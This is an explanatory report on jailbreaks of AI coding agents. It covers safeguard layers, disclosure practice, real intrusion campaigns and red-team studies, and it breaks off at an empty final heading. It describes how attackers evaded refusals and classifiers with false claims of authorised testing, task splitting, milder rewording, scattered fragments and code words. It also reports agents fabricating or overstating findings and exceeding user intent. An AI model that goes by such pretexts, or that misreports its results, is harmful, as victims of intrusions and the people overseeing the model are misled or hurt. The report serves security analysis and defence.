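# Jailbreaks of deployed AI agents and the withholding of attack prompts

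## What it means to jailbreak an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or running commands. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot in its agent mode, are AI agents for software work. Their developers forbid certain uses, such as writing ransomware, and add safeguards, meaning any measures to stop misuse. A jailbreak is a way for a model's own user to get past its safeguards through prompting.

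Jailbreaks have been around as long as public chatbots. Early systems were trivial to jailbreak, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, and defences have improved a great deal since. But in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). People who find a bypass usually describe it in general terms and withhold the exact wording, which protects the public from copycats but leaves outsiders little to check.

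### The agent loop

A chatbot answers a message with a message, while a coding agent runs in a loop, which the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user types an instruction. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines that instruction with standing rules, a list of available tools and a description of the local environment, and sends them to the model as one prompt. The model then produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and returning its output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

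In an everyday example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests" without naming a file or a command. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Researchers call the full record of such a session a trajectory, which includes its messages, tool calls, files and results.

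Because of the loop, an attacker who manipulates an agent can get it to act, whereas a manipulated chatbot only produces text that a person must still understand and act on. In Bolin's words, an agent's output is "not limited to the assistant message". Claude Code, for example, can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. The loop also makes an agent persistent. When it writes faulty code, it reads the error message and tries again, whereas a chatbot's user has to repair the code.

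Some of these acts are permanent. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse the edit, but Anthropic warns that it can't do this for actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments. The damage depends on what the agent can reach. The journalist Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. An agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited file and network access) can do far less than one with a company's passwords. But sandboxes have gaps. The one in Codex covers only its built-in command-line tool, so any tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

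### The layers of safeguards

Developers do not expect any single barrier to hold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model with unusually strict cybersecurity safeguards, describes "defense in depth", in which several imperfect mechanisms together make misuse very difficult. In a companion post, Anthropic lists four layers for that model, each using different information: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

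**Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests. This layer can use more of the session than any other, since the model works from everything in its prompt, including files and tool results. However, the attacker writes directly to the model that judges the request and can include a false justification. Training also can't cover every way of framing a request. In long sessions, the model has less of the original material to work from because the harness compresses older parts into a summary, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

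**Safety classifiers** are separate, smaller models that check requests or outputs and block those they judge harmful. What they catch depends on which text they receive. The original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output as it appeared. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this separation. They could scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking fragments through a body of code to get past the input classifier, or get past the output classifier by having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

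The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the output together with the input that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues tested both designs with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The older pair had 13 high-risk breaches in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. That is less than half the rate, but with only two breaches the difference could easily be due to chance. A later version adds a probe that monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

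These tests covered written answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not measure how well classifiers stop an agent during a coding task, where the harmful part may be a command rather than a written answer. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing activation classifiers that can also block tool calls, which would add a check before the agent acts.

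**Access controls** depend on the user's identity. Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. The reason for such a split is that it is often impossible to tell from text alone whether a request is legitimate. A professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same commands. The difference, Anthropic writes, is who is doing the work and under what authority, and a classifier cannot reliably learn either from the conversation. Access controls can establish who holds an account, but they don't show what that person does with it.

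**Monitoring after the fact** searches stored sessions for patterns of misuse. Because it can compare many whole trajectories, it has the best chance of detecting a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking tasks. But it comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it depends on stored records. Bolin explains that OpenAI does not store data for customers who choose "zero data retention", which presumably leaves the developer much less to review.

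Coding agents also have controls that the user operates. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background. These settings help a user whose agent makes a mistake or is manipulated by someone else, but they offer little protection when the user is the attacker, because the attacker then chooses the mode and approves the actions.

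### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection in who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a school might deploy a tutoring assistant that is allowed to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who gets a full solution from it by pretending to be a teacher who has lost the answer key has jailbroken it.

In a prompt injection, the user is a victim. A third party places an instruction in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter wanted an honest score and doesn't know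 about the hidden instruction. David C says the problem arises because language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside them enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Agents are especially exposed because every file they open and every page they fetch goes into the prompt.

Some sources use "jailbreak" and "injection" interchangeably. For example, *Quantifying the Unruly*, from 0DIN, a company that scores jailbreak techniques, treats them as synonyms. The distinction is useful because the two attacks need different defenses. Warnings and approval prompts can work against an injection because the user and the developer want the same thing, whereas in a jailbreak the developer has to defend the system from the user.

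### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. The pupil's trick is a narrow jailbreak if it only gets the tutor to solve long-division problems, and a universal one if the same opening paragraph produces finished answers in every subject. A well-known universal jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", from the first months of ChatGPT. According to CNAS, users could attach it to almost any forbidden request.

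Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how broadly it must work. CNAS defines it as one that works across many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Cunningham and colleagues require only that it consistently get past safeguards on a majority of the target questions within one field. Their tests were stricter, requiring red-teamers to extract answers to all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An announcement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition and questions were used.

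Whether a jailbreak is found also depends on who is testing. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none found a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find one for an intermediate version, but experts from outside the programme then succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. When testers find no jailbreak, that is stronger evidence that one is hard to find than that none exists.

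More recent tests had similar results. CNAS reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. With Fable 5, AISI produced a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and took days to extend it to multi-step agentic tasks. Getting one forbidden answer is apparently easier than keeping an agent on a forbidden task, but the difference was only days.

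### How software security handles a flaw, and where jailbreaks differ

Software security has a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for people who discover a flaw in someone else's product. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Under its *Global vulnerability disclosure policy*, the security firm NCC Group, for example, gives the vendor a draft of its technical advisory at this stage and helps the vendor understand why the flaw matters. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is, and NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* offers guidance on these steps. Meanwhile, both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) puts the traditional length at a few months. After the vendor releases a fix, a public advisory tells users what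 was wrong and lets other researchers study the flaw. Some vendors also pay outsiders for reports through a bug bounty programme, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in when a flaw affects several vendors.

In this arrangement, secrecy gives the vendor time to make the repair, and publication follows. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed the extension of such programmes to AI safeguards, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* shows that they left much open, including how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses and how public the programmes should be. Two properties of jailbreaks make those questions harder to answer than they are for software.

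A jailbreak usually consists of ordinary language, so anyone can paste it in seconds, though finding it may take much longer. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, universal jailbreaks against the older pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours to discover, by the finders' own count, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. Attack code for ordinary software also circulates, but once a patch is out, it works only on machines that nobody has updated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly before the developer has acted, since others could use it to harvest dangerous information. Some jailbreaks need skilled prompting and many retries, so their wording alone is less useful to a novice.

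Jailbreaks also have no complete fix. David C draws a contrast with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the input as a command, however the attacker words it. Language models have no equivalent, and a filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can always find another phrasing. Machine learning only approximates the line between refusal and compliance from training examples, as CNAS puts it, so some of that line will always be in the wrong place.

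Repair is still possible. After researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. The company said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They may well be right about the speed, but a high blocking rate on known attacks cannot rule out that a slightly different wording still works. A software vendor can say that publishing an attack is reasonably safe once the flaw is patched, but the developer of a language model cannot, because a prompt that no longer works may still give an attacker a starting point.

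## Real attacks carried out with manipulated coding agents

Spies and criminals have used coding agents to break into real organisations since at least mid-2025. Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from the agents' developers, who can read sessions on their own systems and publish summaries of the worst cases. A smaller part comes from outside investigators who recover session logs that attackers left on hacked servers.

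Readers have to take a developer's summary largely on trust. Security firms usually make their reports on hacking campaigns easier to check by publishing indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks. The main complaint about the most famous case was that the developer's report lacked these indicators.

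### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four.

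The operators used two deceptions to get past Claude's refusal training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model it was doing defensive testing. They also built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of the agent. Each job looked routine, and no copy had the context that would have revealed the attack's purpose. The program connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to outside software.

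Each campaign had six stages, beginning when a human operator entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords that gave access to more machines. In the last two stages, it sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and documented the operation. The operators approved the move from scanning to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target.

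Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. It based this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. But Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work, which makes the figure hard to interpret. A two-minute approval adds little to a count of steps, even if the attack could not continue without it. The high request rate also shows only that a machine issued the commands. Anthropic says the attackers' program tracked each attack and moved it from one stage to the next, so some of the autonomy came from ordinary software rather than the model.

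The agent, Claude, frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Monitoring was the one safeguard of those described earlier that eventually worked. Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, after the intrusions had begun. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

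### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic published the pretext, the types of target, the stages of the attack and its own countermeasures, but no prompts, transcripts or indicators of compromise. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary of the objections, adds that the company did not name the victims or explain how it had linked the attackers to China. The Debrief quotes a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, who called the claim an "accusation made without evidence".

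Security researchers objected to Anthropic's report within days. The consultant Kostas T rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who argued that a threat report is meant to help others find the same attack on their own networks. Such reports typically list domain names, file fingerprints, phishing addresses and the attackers' tools. Anthropic had provided none of these, djnn wrote, so outsiders could verify very little.

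The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that hackers with links to China were using language models, and it admitted that this is hard to establish. But it gave its reasons, including the attackers' nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of their campaigns, and it released indicators, so other firms could at least look for the same group.

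There are good reasons to withhold some material. The Debrief suggests that detailed logs and victims' names could help copycats and complicate police work. That reasoning applies well to prompts but less well to indicators such as internet addresses, since a copycat learns almost nothing from an address someone else used. Publishing an address might tell the attackers what investigators have found, but security firms routinely accept that risk.

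Researchers also disputed the claim about autonomy. Several told reporters that agents of the time could not complete multi-step attacks without human input and automated little that older hacking tools did not. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as a hybrid in which humans supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details believable, including the task splitting and the low success rate, but thought the autonomy was overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed with Anthropic on the main point. He called the attacks trivial but said the extent to which the AI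 directed them was new.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic's account could be true even if he was right about the motive, but such a motive would be a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake. Semafor cites research by Australian academics that found vague or repetitive disclosures can make the public more sceptical of a company, and something like that seems to have happened here.

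Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information, according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, both Anthropic and outside experts say that effective AI-driven attacks still need skilled people. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* relays the Wall Street Journal's examples of what the operators typed, from "yes, continue" to a question asking whether Claude was sure about something that looked wrong. Such a question takes seconds to type, but only someone who understands the attack would know to ask it. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how to measure human involvement than about what happened.

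MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has since added the campaign to its public catalogue of attack techniques. It matched each step to a standard technique, which is one of the things djnn had found missing. MITRE worked from the published account, so its entry does not independently confirm the campaign. It is also slightly more cautious about the culprit, describing a "likely China nexus".

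### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

Anthropic had described a smaller operation three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

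The pretext was again authorised security testing, this time under supposed support contracts with the targets. The criminal wrote it into the project's instruction file, along with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets. Claude Code uses this file as guidance in every session, so nobody had to repeat the cover story.

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins and disguised malicious programs as legitimate software. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes based on those amounts. Anthropic says the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but elsewhere in the same report says some exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid.

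This report includes an instruction file, a summary of a hacked network and several ransom notes. Anthropic labels all of them as simulated and replaces the important parts with descriptions in brackets. They make the report look better documented than the one on GTG-1002, and they show what sort of text the criminal used, but nobody could use them to test whether a given safeguard would have stopped it. Anthropic banned the accounts and began to develop a classifier for this kind of activity. It shared technical indicators with "key partners" but did not publish them.

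### The cases of September 2026

By the following year, Anthropic was reporting similar methods from many kinds of attacker. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models. The company chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

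One of them, GTG-20006, was an espionage operation whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state interests. Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or included in its plans. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and drone companies. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

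The most unusual part of the operation was its use of AI agents to maintain its malware. The agents checked whether security products could detect the group's programs. If a product detected a program, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. The human operator mainly adjusted the instruction files for these workflows. In the past, each new detection rule forced attackers to make slow and expensive repairs. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can write new rules.

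The other operators ranged widely in skill and purpose:

- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.
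- A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

Anthropic makes more cautious claims about autonomy here than it did in November 2025. It describes cases ranging from operators who used Claude as an engineering assistant to systems of agents that attacked several victims in parallel for days. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. This is closer to the hybrid Mitrokotsa described than to an attack without human intervention.

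The report also gives defenders more information. Anthropic names malware, lists attackers' aliases and includes sections on indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses that some groups used. This partly answers the complaint about GTG-1002, though for different campaigns. But Anthropic discloses less than before about the safeguards themselves. The cyber case studies contain no prompts and don't describe the cover stories, if there were any, so readers can't tell whether these operators deceived the model, hid their purpose by splitting up the work or met no refusal.

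Several attackers also stole API keys, the credentials with which a customer's software calls a model, and ran their attacks at the customer's expense. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Access controls offer little protection against this because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic banned accounts, added monitoring and shared information with authorities and industry partners, but a ban presumably does less to stop someone who can switch to another stolen key.

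### Fourteen companies and a careless intruder

The most detailed evidence from outside the developers concerns a much less capable attacker. In June 2026, several news sites reported that an amateur had used Claude and Codex to break into 14 companies. The original source is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* by OALABS Research, a group that studies malware.

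An acquaintance of the group discovered an intruder on a server and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because the intruder had installed both agents on that server, the directory held complete trajectories for more than 1,000 sessions, including the models' reasoning. The copy of Claude Code had been stolen from a software developer whose machine was hacked in early February 2026.

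The intruder needed little expertise. He typically gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the attack code and collected the data. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers concluded that he mainly had to frame his requests correctly. He presented the work as security research or as an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company pays specialists to attack it.

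Across all the sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, or about one block per hundred sessions. This count may leave out replies in which a model declined in ordinary words. Most of the blocks came when the intruder asked how to make money from the stolen data, which the agents often recognised as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. He usually got around a block by using milder words and stressing the authorisation. He eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling access. In one session, Claude ranked the hacked companies by their potential ransom value.

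The researchers also triggered these safeguards when they used Claude for harmless work, building a tool to analyse the logs, and it raised several policy violations. In an editor's note, one of the researchers opposes stricter refusals because they would obstruct legitimate professionals, and he doubts that even humans can reliably tell an authorised test from a crime. He adds that the intruder used models at least one generation old (Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex), and that less restrictive models could probably do the same work. The findings therefore describe how those two models behaved in early 2026, and newer safeguards may perform better.

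The figure of 14 companies comes from tools, logs and other files in the intruder's directory. An agent's summary would be weak evidence on its own, because Claude often exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign. A full session log is better evidence because it also contains what the victim's systems returned. There is no sign that the intruder profited. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that he reached a wallet holding about 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted. He also had Claude edit his CV, which gave the researchers his full name.

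OALABS disclosed details that Anthropic usually withholds, including quotes from the intruder's prompts, the model versions and the number of blocks. The quoted prompts probably give little help to copycats, because Anthropic had already published the same cover story twice and thousands of security professionals truthfully describe their work in those terms every day.

### How far other evidence supports the developers

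The security firm Gambit reported that a single attacker targeted nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*. Gambit found that Claude Code generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands run on the agencies' systems. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn stolen data into 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. SlashGear mentions that the pretext in an attack on the Mexican government was a hunt for bug bounty rewards.

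Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* notes that the AI refused some requests and questioned others. The attacker still reached 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million civil records. Gambit's 75% and Anthropic's 80–90% aren't directly comparable, because Gambit counted one kind of action and Anthropic estimated a share of all tactical work.

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, has collected many prompt logs that attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these logs show hackers of all skill levels easily getting around safeguards. Such collections include only attackers who failed to protect their logs, so they probably underrepresent skilled attackers. Developers' reports, in contrast, favour the most striking operations.

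More cases followed in October 2026. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a campaign that reached 429 website administration panels and took records from four Ukrainian organisations. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched for a couple of weeks as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies.

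The recovered logs confirm the general pattern in Anthropic's reports. Attackers use coding agents to carry out intrusions, and a false claim of authorised work can be enough to get the agent's help. The logs also weaken the 2025 objection that agents could not manage several steps of an attack without close guidance, since the intruder in the OALABS case often gave almost no direction.

For GTG-1002, the attribution to China, the number of successful intrusions and the estimate of 80–90% still depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot ask them. The claims about GTG-20006 have somewhat better support. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on one of the group's methods, which it calls CaptiveCrunch and which redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malicious servers. The report is outside evidence for the method, but only Anthropic has described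 what Claude did in the operation.

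## Why agents comply with work they would refuse in a chat

The models behind coding agents usually refuse a plain request for help with a crime. Yet attackers have used the same kinds of model to break into companies, often by doing little more than falsely claiming that the work was authorised. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, attribute part of this gap to testing methods. Testers still often treat an agent as a chatbot, sending it one harmful prompt and grading one reply. In a real coding session, the model and its filters see much less evidence of harm.

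### Causes in the design

A model can't verify who is asking or under what authority. The GTG-1002 operators exploited this by claiming to be testing defences. Even a close reading of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wanted requests that would be harmful no matter who made them, so they had to exclude any that became harmless once they removed the stated intent. Even then, their outside experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, because the same procedures can have educational or industrial uses. If specialists with time to reflect can't agree, a model is unlikely to settle the question from the wording alone.

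Steps that are harmless on their own may also be harmful in combination. A backup program finds a user's files, encrypts them and copies them to another machine. Ransomware can do the same three things, and a programmer could ask for each part without mentioning what the program is for. An agent that refused every step that might contribute to an attack would be useless for ordinary programming.

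A chatbot's forbidden answer appears in its reply, where a filter can check it. An agent can instead write the same text into a script or a table of test data, then tell the user only that it has updated the file. A filter that checks only chat replies would miss it. Developers can fix this in principle, because the model generates the file's contents before the harness saves them, but they have to build their filters to check those contents too.

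Finally, a long session can make a late harmful request look routine, because the prompt already contains a long record of ordinary files, errors and fixes. Kumar and Maple argue that refusing at that point looks more like failing to finish the job than like a safety decision. Developers want agents to persist until the work is done, but that persistence can have side effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the models, states that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Overstepping an honest user's instructions is a different failure from helping a criminal, but both could come from giving too much weight to completing the task.

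### The GitHub Copilot study

Kumar and Maple, of the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the same models would refuse the same requests in different settings. Between April and June 2026, they ran GitHub Copilot inside the code editor Visual Studio Code with two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). They took 204 harmful prompts from three public collections. Harmful programming tasks, such as writing malware, made up 78 of the prompts, and the rest covered a wider range of harms. The four models gave 816 answers to judge in each setting.

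Three of the four settings were direct tests. The researchers typed the prompt into the chat, asked the agent to read it from a data file and answer it, or asked for a single code edit that would include the harmful answer. In the fourth, they spread the goal over a development workflow, a series of requests that resembled ordinary software work. They supplied the harmful questions but never the answers, and ran Copilot in its default configuration.

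Each direct test produced 8 unsafe answers out of 816, or about 1%. All were responses to programming prompts, and half came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The development workflow produced unsafe answers all 816 times. They began to appear after about six exchanges, and the researchers did not try to find a shorter sequence.

An answer counted as unsafe only if it was specific and actionable and did what the prompt asked. Partial answers and general discussion counted as failed attacks. Two experts rated every answer from the workflow without knowing which model had written it, and they agreed on all 816.

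The models refused the single code edit as often as they refused in chat, even though the edit would also have put the forbidden answer in a file. Writing to a file is therefore not enough to get past a model's refusal training, although it may still get past a filter outside the model. The context that builds up over a session seems to matter more.

However, the study can't show how much of the effect comes from coding. All three direct tests had a single step, and the study did not include a long, ordinary conversation for comparison. An earlier attack called Crescendo steers chatbots towards forbidden answers over several turns, so some of the effect may come from the extra turns alone. Other work that Kumar and Maple review suggests that the coding environment contributes too. One benchmark, RedCode, found that agents accept unsafe operations more readily when the request is in code than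 in plain language. Another, JAWS-Bench, found that coding agents become more vulnerable as they move from a bare prompt to a fuller workspace.

The perfect score is strong evidence that the method worked on all four models, but weaker evidence that every new attempt would succeed. The researchers started each run in a fresh session but usually added the prompts in small batches, so the 816 answers apparently came from far fewer than 816 separate attempts. Each later batch resembled one the agent had already accepted. The experts rated only answers from the workflow, with no refusals mixed in, so their complete agreement doesn't show how reliably they would have recognised a failed attack. The harm in the study was forbidden text in a file, not attacks carried out by the agents.

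The result may not carry over to other products. Kumar and Maple tested one editor and models from two developers, and those developers can change their hosted models and filters at any time. The researchers informed the affected companies and withheld the exact prompts, which they acknowledge limits replication.

### How much effort a jailbreak now takes

Kumar and Maple started with a method that worked. Other researchers have measured how much time or money it takes to find one.

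FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a comparison of four leading models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The full test set had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a small sample and dropped those that did poorly. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

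The table combines their counts with the cost estimates in the technical report and in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
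| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries shows that working combinations are rare, not that none exist. The true rate could still be almost 4 in 1,000, by the type of confidence interval Timm and colleagues use for their counts.

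Their counts for the weaker models are probably too low. The automated graders missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes when checked against human ratings of 600 responses. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on only about 73% and fall short of the threshold.

The gap between models matters because attackers can choose among them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on the weakest model they can use. If so, strict safeguards at one company may mainly send attackers to another.

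AISI, the UK government's testing institute, measures effort in hours of expert work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

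AISI apparently had similar success with GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

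Anthropic's January 2026 test, in which red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, looks much more reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues report that the red-teamers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The red-teamers found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. A flaw counted as high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

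Attackers and developers now also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6.

### Why the results differ

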